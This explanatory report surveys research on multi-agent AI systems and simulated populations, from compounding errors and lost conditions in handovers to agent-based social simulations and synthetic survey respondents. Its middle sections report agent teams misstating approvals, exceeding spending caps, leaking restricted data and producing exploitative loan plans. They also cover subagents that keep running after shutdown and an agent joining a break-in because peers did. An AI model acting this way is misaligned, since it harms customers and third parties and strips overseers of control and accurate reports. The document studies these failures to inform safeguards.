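The factor of seventeen measures how much extra computing work comes from coordination failures, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the tokens in the record of a run (its trace). It can't mean seventeen times as many wrong answers, because single agents already failed on 53.4% of the tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often. Kim and colleagues measure wrong answers separately, by dividing the team's failure rate by the single agent's, and this ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents, for example, failed on 63% of the tasks on average, and 63 divided by 53.4 is 1.18.

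Even as a measure of extra work, 17.2 is hard to interpret. Independent agents don't coordinate, and elsewhere in the study Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures among them. They explain that each agent makes its own mistakes and nothing corrects these before they reach the combined answer, which describes missing checks more than failed coordination. Amplification also did little to predict how well a team performed. It had no significant effect of its own once Kim and colleagues accounted for other properties such as efficiency. Its combined effect with the single agent's score was significant, but not after they corrected for the number of effects they had tested.

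In the study, teams whose agents checked one another's work, directly or through a lead agent, had a factual error rate 22.7% lower on average than single agents. The reduction was 31.4% in financial analysis, where structured figures make checking easier. Teams whose agents worked independently had a rate 4.6% higher than single agents.

Checking also reduced omissions more than it reduced calculation errors. Single agents left out facts they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, and central coordination cut this to 8.3%. It cut errors that build up in calculations only from 21–24% to 18.3%. In hybrid teams, these calculation errors rose to 26.4% because the agents passed rounding errors on to each other.

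### Ten steps at 98%

Small error rates compound over a long job. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 98% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If a checker catches and repairs three quarters of the errors, each step fails only 0.5% of the time, and the job's chance of success rises to 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%.

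Real errors are not independent, but this doesn't always lower the success rate. Suppose the team's only error is misreading the request in one job out of fifty, which ruins all ten steps of that job. Each step is still right 98% of the time, but now 98% of jobs succeed as well.

The assumption matters more for the checkers. If a second checker also catches three quarters of the errors, and its misses are independent of the first one's, only one error in sixteen gets past both, and about 99% of the jobs succeed. If both checkers miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 95%, even though each checker still catches three quarters of the errors.

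There are good reasons to expect agents in a team to miss the same errors. A reviewing agent often runs on the same model as the agent it reviews. Pitre and colleagues found more failures to recover from errors in teams built from a single model than in mixed teams, and suggest that agents running on the same model share blind spots. The agents also start from the same request, so an ambiguous word can mislead all of them, and subagents that use the same search engine will find the same bad websites. Finally, each agent builds on what it receives. After the mistake at the sixth step in *Who Broke the System?*, the later agents could have done their parts well and still produced a wrong result.

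A check is therefore more useful if it adds information the agents don't already have. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, enlarging the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting the agents look up documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

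## Whether a team of well-behaved agents behaves well

A team of agents can give its user exactly what they asked for and still do something it shouldn't. Suppose a bank asks for a plan to raise its lending profits by 25%. If the plan's arithmetic is wrong, the bank will find out when profits fall short. But the plan may reach the target by steering poor households into loans they have to keep refinancing. Comparing the plan with the request won't reveal that problem, because the plan does what the bank asked.

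Conduct has to be judged against a standard set beforehand. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns against inferring misalignment, a departure from what people intended, from a bad outcome alone, since people can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards. Harm is also an unreliable sign of bad conduct because a well-behaved system can cause it by accident and a badly behaved one may cause none. For a team of agents, the standard might be a law, a company's spending limit or the principles a developer used to train the model. A team can break such a standard even if each agent would keep to it when working alone.

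### What gets lost between agents

Instructions often come with conditions, which are easy to drop because the sentence still reads well without them. A team can therefore misreport a decision without any agent lying. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) ran ten recent models through simulated company workflows. In one run, a finance manager is personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. A later summary leaves out that limitation, the customer database lists the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer presents the discount as approved. In 38 of 150 runs of this workflow, the final email misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval.

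Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a similar drift in a simulated service company, where five agents handled a customer's outage. The finance agent's account mentioned "release timing" but left out the decision to hold an approval. The engineering agent worked from that account and dropped the decision altogether, and the operations agent worked from engineering's version. When all five agents received the full evidence in the fifth round, they did not correct their account, and the billing record ended up wrong in the company's favour. A single agent given the same scenario did not drift. But the author had to discard several scenarios in which the team stayed accurate, so the example is weak evidence of how often teams drift.

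Information also gets lost on its way back to the lead agent. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a subagent looking for economic growth figures couldn't open a World Bank page because the site doesn't allow bots. The subagent didn't report this, so the lead agent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats such losses like errors that compound over a long job. If each handover loses 3% of the user's intent, about 14% is lost after five handovers. The 3% is an assumption, and intent isn't lost evenly. For example, the message about the discount arrived mostly intact but without the part that mattered.

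Some rules apply to the team as a whole, and individual agents may not see a breach as their responsibility. In another of Ma and colleagues' workflows, five service agents could each compensate the same customer up to a limit, and the company also capped the total. The combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. Each agent could look up the earlier payments, but the agents did so less often when the researchers put them under more pressure to perform. In a third workflow, a specialist agent's restricted information reached someone who wasn't entitled to it in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but never did.

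Agents also defer to one another. Reviewers investigating an incident wrongly blamed an outside supplier in 1.7% of runs when an intern had suggested it, and in 20% when a vice-president with power over them had. A follow-up with 48 runs pointed to the power rather than the title as the cause, but it was too small to be conclusive.

Social psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports something similar in 22,500 interactions with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models could either work out an answer themselves or go along with the group. The result is about how they react to the idea of a group, because they did not exchange messages with real colleagues.

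### Twelve tasks for a team and for one agent

Most of these examples include no comparison with one agent doing the whole job. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, mainly with Claude Opus 4.1, which is no longer current.

A simulated consultancy handled ten of the twelve tasks. In each, a client asked for a business plan in a situation resembling a case where a US federal agency took action against a company, for example over discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its proposal.

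The other two tasks went to a software team. In one, the program had to recommend fifty news articles from a collection that included fake news, with the goal of attracting as many views as possible. The researchers had assigned view counts that tended to be higher for fake articles. In the other, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. A project manager agent divided up the work, and the coding agents approved one another's parts. The single agent got extra iterations because it had to do all the work itself.

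Seven language models from different developers graded the proposals on two scales from 1 to 7. Plans scored higher on the business scale if they were specific, original, quick and profitable. The ethics scale was based on the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude, including those on discrimination, privacy and cruelty. For the software, the business measures were total views and cost per patient, and the ethics measures were the share of fake articles and the share of missed sepsis cases. Shen and colleagues converted all these measures to a scale from 0 to 1. Their "ethics" score measures whether the agents keep to their developer's standard, which is narrower than ethics in general.

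One client, a bank, wanted more profit from consumer loans and noted that its most profitable customers were often poor or from certain minorities. In one run, the single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer loans and financial education. Its plan scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. A team suggested concentrating on areas with household incomes below $45,000, selling loans with eighteen-month refinancing cycles and preparing paperwork to defend the plan to regulators. Its plan scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

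The table shows the average difference between teams and single agents, based on fifteen runs of each consultancy scenario and fifty of each software task. A plus sign means the teams scored higher.

| Task | Score | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Business | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Consultancy | Ethics | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News | Business | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| News | Ethics | −0.142 | −0.142 |
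| Sepsis | Business | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| Sepsis | Ethics | −0.154 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, single agents refused more often than teams did, and a refusal earned a high ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues left refusals out, the gap in the consultancy only fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the seven-point scale. They also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them, judging what each plan would do and ignoring its phrasing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not experts in ethics.

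The effect depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, it almost vanished in the consultancy and the sepsis task. It stayed the same size in the news task, where the newer model improved equally alone and in a team. GPT-4.1 already had low ethics scores when working alone, so a team could not score much lower. Teams running on GPT-5 mini were worse at business than single agents, partly because they often failed to send their emails or format them correctly. An earlier version of the paper was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The current title has "can be" in place of "are", and Shen and colleagues state in a summary that not all AI organisations are less ethical than single agents.

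### Other explanations for the gap

Shen and colleagues base their explanation on the agents' messages. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did them without considering the plan as a whole. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the other agents ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. The final proposal therefore came mostly from the agents that had gone along with the request, whereas a single agent that objects has no other agents to continue the work without it.

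The software team is a less convincing example. In one run, the team's documentation said the system would minimise misinformation, but the ranking code put the articles with the highest misinformation scores at the top. Of the fifty recommended articles, 88% were fake, compared with 20% for a single agent. Shen and colleagues attribute this to misalignment caused by dividing up the task, but it could equally be an ordinary bug. The request had asked for more than five million views and less than 5% misinformation, and the team missed both targets, so the output was wrong as well as harmful. In the documentation, the limit on misinformation had also risen from 5% to 20% without comment, which shows how a requirement can change as it passes through a team.

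The prompts might explain part of the gap, since an agent told that it is a cost analyst may behave like a ruthless one. Giving the single agent the same list of roles only partly rules this out, because simulating a cost analyst in a discussion is different from being assigned the job. Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies of three to sixteen agents, with different roles and reporting lines. These differences had little effect, but the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics had a large effect.

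Teams also write and revise more text than a single agent, which gives them more chances to find a lucrative plan. Kim and colleagues gave both sides the same token budget in their comparison of teams, but Shen and colleagues don't report doing so. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows why the budget matters. A group of cooperating agents found 266 software vulnerabilities and a set of independent agents found 21, but the group used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the parts that both searched, they found about the same number per token.

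Computation could therefore explain some of the teams' business advantage. It explains the drop in ethics scores less well, because the scores of Opus 4.5 teams barely dropped in two of the three settings. In the software tasks, the effect of team size differed between models. Opus 4.1 teams scored lower on ethics than single agents whether they had two, four or eight members, while the scores of Opus 4.5 teams fell as the teams grew.

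Part of the business advantage comes from the grading, since the business scores partly measure willingness to do what the client asked. A proposal loses marks if it replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one, so an agent that offers the bank a fairer kind of loan can hardly score well. The software tasks don't have this flaw because they are scored by running the programs, and the gaps there are much smaller. The evidence is enough to show that a model can behave acceptably alone and worse in a team. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that dividing up the work is the only cause.

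### Does safety carry over from agents to groups?

Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes the general version of this claim in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which the foundation published in August 2026. Anderson argues that many safety properties do not "compose", meaning that a group need not have the properties of its members and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has.

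One such property is corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes a simple case in which a lead agent stops when told to, but the subagents it started keep running. Anderson also points to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI agent carried on partly because its peers were doing so, though the agents involved may already have been looking for ways to cheat. Großmann adds that even a well-behaved group can do harm once it competes with other groups or changes how people and institutions behave.

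A single counterexample is enough to show that a team of well-behaved agents need not behave well, but it doesn't show that teams usually behave worse than their members. The agents in these experiments also weren't perfectly aligned to begin with. When Opus 4.1 wrote proposals on its own, its average ethics score was 5.75 out of 7. A sceptic could therefore say that teams only bring out faults the model already had. Even so, an operator who had tested only the single agent would be surprised by how the team behaved.

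The usual reply is that a group can regain some of these properties if somebody is responsible for them. For the orphaned subagents, the lead agent only has to pass on the order to stop. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent diffusion of responsibility. Strange Loop Canon suggests having one agent keep the official record. In some of the discarded scenarios, all the agents could read the same document, and the company behaved "like a group editing one note".

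Ma and colleagues have the best evidence for this reply. They changed each workflow at the point where it had failed, for example by making a requester's permissions travel with the request. In 100 new runs, the targeted failures occurred only three times. However, the new runs used one model, and an audit produced thirty other findings. The repairs also concerned rules that a program or a reviewer can check fairly easily, such as a spending cap, and it is harder to write a check for a rule like "Don't exploit poor borrowers".

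Adding a reviewer is not enough. Shen and colleagues write that simple review steps failed to close their gap, though they give no figures. In their software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer approved a colleague's strategy that maximised misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced one. Putting an agent in charge doesn't always help either. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, appointing one of them chief executive made little difference, although that test measured how well they worked together, not how ethically they behaved.

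A central reviewer also needs the right information. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held facts the others lacked, which should have led the group to the right one. Groups running on most models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. A reviewer that reads only summaries is in much the same position as those groups, so giving it the original request and the evidence will help more than giving it the final decision.

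### What an operator can govern

Reid and colleagues point out that organisations have long had rules for coordinating imperfect people, and that many of these rules also work for agents. The rules are easiest to apply when one organisation runs the whole team.

Permissions should get narrower as work moves down the team. A subagent that needs to read an invoice shouldn't inherit the lead agent's authority to pay it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this narrowing because it limits how much damage a misunderstanding can do. A request from another agent doesn't prove that anyone authorised the action, so the system should check authorisation when an agent acts, and no agent should both propose and approve a payment. Permissions would not have helped with the bank's loan plan, because the agents in the consultancy only wrote a proposal, which they were entitled to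 do.

The format of a handover matters too. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks an assistant to book a trip to Sydney. The assistant passes the request on in ordinary prose, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the agents had used a form with required fields, the empty departure-airport field would have prompted a question. A required field can also pass on an ethical condition, but only if the form's designer thought to include one.

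Human approval is most useful for actions that are hard to undo or that affect people outside the organisation. People who must approve everything get tired and start agreeing by reflex. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest leaving small, reversible actions to fixed rules and limiting how many decisions each reviewer handles. Reviewers also need the power to stop the agents and reverse the agents' actions. Reserving some decisions for people helps them stay in practice.

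Records should show which agent did what, and on whose behalf. Even a complete record may not identify a culprit. When five permitted payments together exceed a cap, no single payment is the mistake. A person or an organisation has to be made answerable for the result in advance, since an agent has no job to lose and can't be sued. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every agent a named owner.

The owner also needs to test the whole team in the arrangement in which it will work. This takes many runs, because the same team can behave differently each time it starts from the same point. The owner also controls only the organisation's own agents. If a customer sends an agent to negotiate a refund, the company can set permissions and keep records only for its own agent.

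## How a simulated population is built and run

The members of a simulated population have no set task, so the designer has to give them other reasons to act, such as memories, habits and neighbours. Many later designers borrowed from Park and colleagues, who built the town of twenty-five agents in which Sam Moore ran for mayor.

### A day in the town

Before the simulation starts, the software splits each inhabitant's persona into phrases and stores them as memories. John Lin, who runs the pharmacy, starts with ten memories. One is that he has known the Moores next door for a few years, but he has no memories of events from those years.

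Each agent starts the day with a plan. The software gives the model a summary of the agent and of the previous day, followed by an unfinished list, which the model completes with five to eight entries. John's son Eddy, the music student, has classes from ten, works on a composition from one to five and eats dinner at half past five. The model then breaks the entries into hours and the hours into pieces of five to fifteen minutes, so Eddy has a snack at 4:00 and takes a short walk at 4:05. Without a plan, the model chooses whatever seems plausible at that moment, so it would send Klaus Mueller, another student, to lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

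The agent John gets up at seven, has breakfast and checks the news. Before leaving for class, Eddy tells him how much he is enjoying the composition. The conversation is stored in John's memory, so he can tell his wife Mei what Eddy said when she asks about Eddy a little later. By nine John has opened the pharmacy counter.

At each time step, the software adds an agent's observations to its memory and asks the model whether the agent should continue with its plan or react. In one example, John comes home early and sees Eddy out walking. The software looks up what John remembers about Eddy and his walks, and the model suggests that John ask Eddy about the composition. John does so, and the model writes a new plan for the rest of his day.

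Each action starts as a sentence, and the software must then find a place for it. The map is a tree in which the town contains buildings, the buildings contain rooms and the rooms contain objects. For Eddy's walk, the model first chooses the family's house from the places Eddy knows, and then the garden. An ordinary path-finding program moves his figure there. Agents know only the parts of the map they have seen, and a description can omit what any real resident would know. For example, some agents entered shops after closing time, and others walked in on someone in a one-person bathroom because they took the label "dorm bathroom" to mean that it had room for several people.

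### Choosing what to remember

An agent's record, which Park and colleagues call its memory stream, soon outgrows the context window. Each entry has a text, the time of its creation and the time when the software last retrieved it. To choose entries for a prompt, the software gives each one a score:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the entry was last retrieved. The model scores each new entry's importance from 1 to 10, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone out on a date. Relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the current situation. The software turns both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculates how nearly they point in the same direction (their cosine similarity).

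The software then rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the agent's memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights, the α's, to 1. The software puts as many of the highest-scoring memories into the prompt as will fit.

Suppose a neighbour asks John about the election, and two of his memories have the following rescaled values, which are made up:

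| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John is eating breakfast | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| John heard that Sam is running for mayor | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The election scores higher. If recency counted four times as much, breakfast would score 4.2 and the election 3.8, and John might have nothing to say about Sam. What an agent seems to care about therefore depends partly on three weights the designer chose.

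Rescaling also gives recency more influence on the ranking. After a full day, the raw recency score has only fallen to about 0.89, which would hardly affect the ranking. Rescaling stretches the range, so on the second day an entry that the software hasn't retrieved since the start gets 0 and a fresh one gets 1. Each retrieval resets a memory's recency, which makes the software more likely to retrieve it again.

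Retrieval sometimes returns only part of what an agent should remember. One agent, Tom Moreno, remembered that he was going to discuss the election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party, but wasn't sure whether there was a party.

Agents that remember only observations also make shallow choices. When a user asked Klaus, who had only observations to draw on, whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a neighbour in his dorm whom he often passed but hardly knew. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection. Once the importance marks of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a day, the software gives the model the agent's last 100 entries and prompts it to write three questions that those entries could answer. The software then retrieves memories for each question, and the model draws conclusions from them, citing the entries it used.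 One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. With reflections like this in his memory, he chose Maria, who also does research.

Reflections can build on earlier reflections, so a mistaken one could serve as evidence for the next. Still, they seem to help. When 100 people ranked agents' answers by believability, the full design came first, and ratings fell as Park and colleagues removed reflection, then planning, then observations.

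### What a persona leaves to the model

Writing every persona by hand, as Park and colleagues did, would take too long for a large population. The simplest alternative is a one-line demographic description. One version in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) gives the model only a person's sex, age, education and income. The model has to fill in everything else, including job and politics.

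In another version from the same study, a model is prompted to act as a creative writer and turn the demographic data into a biography of 120 to 150 words, with a name, hobbies, a family and a most memorable experience. The result reads more like a person, but the model invented the added details, so the biography contains no more evidence about anyone real than the demographic line did.

To create personas for up to a million users, the social media simulator *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws each user's age, personality type and profession from population statistics, and a language model writes the biography. It draws each trait separately, so the simulated population can have the right numbers of teenagers and managers but far too many teenage managers.

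Personas can also be based on real people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built several personas for each of 1,052 American adults. One used demographics, another a paragraph the participant wrote about themselves, and others the participant's survey answers, an interview, or both. A voice program interviewed each person for about two hours, starting with their life story and asking follow-up questions, and the transcripts average about 6,500 words. This much detail leaves the model much less to guess about a person. The richer personas predicted participants' other survey answers better than the demographic ones did, but they were no better at predicting choices in economic games.

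Survey answers are easier than interviews to collect and to compare between people, but they rarely include reasons. *MOSAIC* (2025), a simulated social network, uses software to rewrite survey answers as a first-person description. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses more than 11,000 hours of existing interviews with 1,000 public figures, or about eleven hours per person, instead of conducting new ones. However, public figures may reveal more of their public image than of themselves in interviews.

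Persona details can also come from a person's past posts. For *S³*, a simulation of social networks, Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023) used language models to infer users' age, gender and occupation from their posts and profiles. On test data, the models got gender right 71% of the time and were off on age by about seven and a half years on average. An agent treats a wrong guess in its persona as fact. Posts also reveal little about people who mostly read rather than post.

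Whatever the source, the model fills any gaps from its training data. In the simulated town, for example, Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*.

### Who meets whom, and what they see

Agents in a simulated social network meet through links rather than by being near each other, as they do in a simulated town. Gao and colleagues copied the links between real users, so a post reaches only the accounts that follow its author. Designers without such data generate a network, often one in which new members are more likely to link to those who already have many links. This produces a few accounts with huge followings, as on real platforms.

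The choice of network can change the result. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, placed 1,000 agents in six networks and let them exchange opinions for twenty simulated days. In the three sparse networks, supporters and sceptics each still made up 33% to 39% of the agents at the end. In the three dense networks, including a real friendship network from the streaming site Twitch, sceptics made up 49% to 64%.

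On social media, a feed also decides what people see. Yang and colleagues' version of X shows posts from accounts an agent follows, ranked by likes, and posts from strangers. It scores strangers' posts by multiplying how recent the post is, how many followers its author has and how closely it matches the agent's profile and recent posts. Their version of Reddit ranks posts by a "hot score" that Reddit has made public:

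*h* = log₁₀(max(|*u* − *d*|, 1)) + sign(*u* − *d*) · (*t* − *t*₀) / 45,000

Here *u* and *d* are the upvotes and downvotes, *t* is the time of posting in seconds and *t*₀ is a fixed date. Votes count logarithmically, so a surplus of 100 upvotes adds 2 points and a surplus of 10 adds 1. The less popular post therefore scores the same if it was posted 45,000 seconds, or twelve and a half hours, later. When Yang and colleagues removed the feed from their version of X, news stopped spreading early in most groups. When a rumour spreads widely in such a simulation, the ranking formula may therefore be as much the cause as the agents' behaviour.

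A simulation also needs a rule for advancing time. Yang and colleagues use three-minute steps and set each agent's probability of being active separately for each hour of the day. For agents that represent real users, the probabilities come from those users' posting history. Setting them all to 1, so that every agent acted at every step, made the simulated spread of posts match the real data less closely. Guan and colleagues instead keep a chronological queue of events, and their software processes simultaneous events of the same kind together.

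Much of a simulation runs without a language model. In a simulated epidemic, for example, infection could follow a fixed probability while a model determines whether a sick person stays at home. *ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds simulations, lists 26 basic operations, such as sending a message, transferring money or creating a link between two agents. Only one uses a language model to make a decision. Agents can also follow simple rules throughout, as in traditional agent-based models.

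### Film viewers and bargainers

The same parts can represent people other than townspeople and social media users. In Agent4Rec, one of the systems in Yang and colleagues' comparison, the environment is a recommender system that suggests films to the thousand viewers with tastes from MovieLens ratings. Each viewer responds with one of five types of action. A company could use such viewers to test a new recommender before any customer sees it. However, the ratings show only how much someone liked the films they rated, not why they liked them or what they would think of other films. The model's training data also covers many famous films, so a simulated viewer may like a classic because critics do.

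Simulated trade needs accounts and rules of exchange. Guan and colleagues gave agents personas from a worldwide survey and had 300 pairs play ten rounds of the Ultimatum Game, in which one agent proposes how to split 100 units and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The average offer fell from 40 in the first round to about 27 in the last. Refusals peaked at 19% in the seventh round and then dropped to around 2%, so the agents receiving offers ended up accepting less. This is the simplest form of bargaining, and a full market would also need rival buyers and sellers, stocks of goods and a way for prices to form.

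The choice of model also affects the results. In a related game, one agent could send part of $10 to another. The amount sent was tripled, and the receiver decided how much to return. Agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano sent different amounts on average, but with both models, agents with more education sent more.

### From twenty-five agents to a billion

Simulating two days in the town took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars. Larger simulations have had to use simpler agents.

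| System | Agents | What an agent can do | What it remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative Agents* (2023) | 25 | Anything the model can describe in a sentence | Everything it has seen and done, with reflections and plans |
| *S³* (2023) | 8,563 and 17,945 | Forward a post, write one or do nothing | The messages that influence it most |
| *OASIS* (2024) | 1 million | Eight actions, such as posting, liking and following | Posts it has seen and its own past actions |
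| Light Society (2025) | 1 billion | Agree, disagree or stay neutral | Its current opinion |

Gao and colleagues based their simulation on real people and the real links between them, but their agents have no daily life. The agents read and write about a single topic, which is gender discrimination in the smaller network and nuclear energy in the larger one. Their emotions have three levels (calm, moderate and intense), and their attitudes can only be positive or negative. The researchers left out bots, which are common on real platforms. The two figures in the table count the users in the data, but Yang and colleagues list the system at 1,000 agents, so a model may have simulated only some of those users.

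In the million-agent run of *OASIS*, 196 agents represented real users with large followings and the rest were invented. All of them ran on a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The run covered 60 steps, or three simulated hours, and took up to a week on 24 graphics processors. At each step, an ordinary agent had a 1% chance of becoming active, so its chance of staying inactive throughout was 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. This means that probably only about 450,000 of the million agents ever acted, which may be realistic, since many real users only read.

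The number of agents can still affect how they behave. Yang and colleagues showed agents false statements and found no sign of herd behaviour in their comments when there were 100 agents. With 10,000, an initial dislike led to more comments disagreeing with the statement.

Light Society, Guan and colleagues' system, simulates a billion agents by replacing the language model with a much smaller model trained to imitate its answers. For each topic, Gemini 2.0 Flash first decided the outcomes of about 400,000 encounters in which one agent tries to influence another. A small neural network learned to predict these outcomes from the two agents' personas and opinions, and the researchers then used it to fill in a table of every possible encounter. With 10,000 personas and three opinions on each side, the table has 10,000 × 10,000 × 3 × 3, or 900 million, entries. During the billion-agent run, the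 software only looks up results in this table, and the agents generate no dialogue.

This process loses a lot of detail. On average, 100,000 agents share each persona, and encounters with the same combination of personas and opinions always have the same outcome. The 200 million best-connected agents influence others without being influenced themselves. The stand-in also copies the original model imperfectly. Guan and colleagues compared five kinds of stand-in with the original model on a statement about AI and unemployment. The share of encounters that changed an agent's mind was off by 8.6 percentage points for the kind used in the billion-agent run and by up to 19.4 for the others. In a test with 10,000 agents, however, opinions followed a similar course whether the stand-in handled none, some or all of the encounters.

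The main drawback of a stand-in is that it works only on the topic it was trained on, whereas a language model can respond to statements it has never seen. *APS* (2026) trained a similar stand-in on 8 million language-model decisions from a million-agent run and used it to simulate 10 million agents. A new topic, population or prompt format would generally require new decisions from the language model and more training. Another shortcut is to query the language model once for a whole group, such as people of the same age and gender. AgentTorch simulates 8.4 million agents this way, but it treats everyone in a group alike.

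More agents make the results steadier, but they cannot correct a bias that all of them get from the same model. Guan and colleagues repeated a billion-agent run five times with different random choices, and the share holding each opinion varied by less than 0.01%. But when they had the language model generate encounters about short videos in French instead of Chinese, the share of encounters that changed someone's mind fell from 30% to 25%. They used far smaller groups for richer behaviour, and ran 150 agents when they wanted free conversation and memory.

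Headline agent counts can therefore mislead. The title of Li, Hao and colleagues' *MatrAIx* (2026) refers to 8.3 billion "persona agents", about one for every person alive. But a persona is only a text, and the number of personas doesn't show how many of them act or how often a language model decides what they do. The 25 million agents reported by He and colleagues are a total across thirteen separate simulations.

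### Simulations built from a written request

A researcher no longer has to program all of this. The system built by He and colleagues turns a request in ordinary language into a specification. It can draw people from surveys and censuses, places from online maps, weather from public records and links from collections of real networks. A language model then combines the 26 operations into a simulation program, which the software checks and runs.

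The fixed operations are there because language models make mistakes when they write a whole simulator from scratch, and a coding error can change how the simulated society behaves. He and colleagues gave five language models the same 193 requests. When the models wrote code freely, their average scores differed by up to 67 points out of 200. With the fixed operations, the gap shrank to 26 points. *ABSClaw* scored 169, against 149 for each of two other systems, OneSim and SOCIA-EVO. Half of the score depends on whether the program runs and meets the requirements, and the other half on a language model's judgement of the code and of how plausible the results look. The scoring doesn't involve any comparison with a real society. S-Researcher, another system from 2026, automates more of the work, from designing the experiment to writing the report.

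Combining real data from different sources can also introduce errors. In *ABSClaw*, the survey respondents and the network come from different sources, and the network's members are anonymous, so the software assigns respondents to positions in it. The respondents and the pattern of links are real, but the friendships between particular respondents are invented. Real friends often resemble each other in age or politics, so an assignment that ignores this could make opinions spread too easily between groups.

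A short request leaves even more to the system. About a third of the 193 requests have only 13 to 20 words and don't specify how the agents should work. If a city official asks only how a higher bus fare would affect commuting, the system's language model may decide whether the simulated commuters own cars, how much they earn and whether they can work from home. An official who never reads the program won't know which of those choices produced the answer.

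## How closely synthetic respondents match real people

Simulated populations are easiest to check with surveys, because the agents don't interact and real people have often answered the same questions. A synthetic respondent is a model that answers a survey question in place of a person, and researchers call a set of them a silicon sample. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from data about one real person, such as the interviews that Park, Zou and colleagues turned into personas.

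The main attraction of synthetic respondents is that surveying them is far cheaper than surveying real people. Tewari's essay *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* mentions a provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people.

Synthetic respondents can match the public's overall answers without matching those of any group within it, and they can match every group's answers without predicting what a particular person will say. People who disagree about the method often cite results from different levels, whether the whole public, groups or individuals.

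### Three favourable results

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues described thousands of individual participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, to a language model and had it predict each person's vote. Sleegers's *Synthetic respondents*, a table of the evidence on the method, lists the main result as a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94. Verasight, a polling company, describes it in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* as a 90% match with people's actual votes, which is a different measure. Votes are also easy to predict for people who identify with a party, and Sleegers notes that the method failed for independents.

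Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, tested synthetic answers against the same election survey. The answers varied far less than real ones and shifted with the wording of the prompt. Even an identical prompt gave different results over three months. The synthetic data also distorted relationships, such as the one between age and dislike of a party. According to Sleegers, 48% of the estimated relationships differed from those in the human data, with the sign flipped in 32% of cases. A flipped sign could make older people look more hostile to a party when they are less so, even in a sample with accurate averages.

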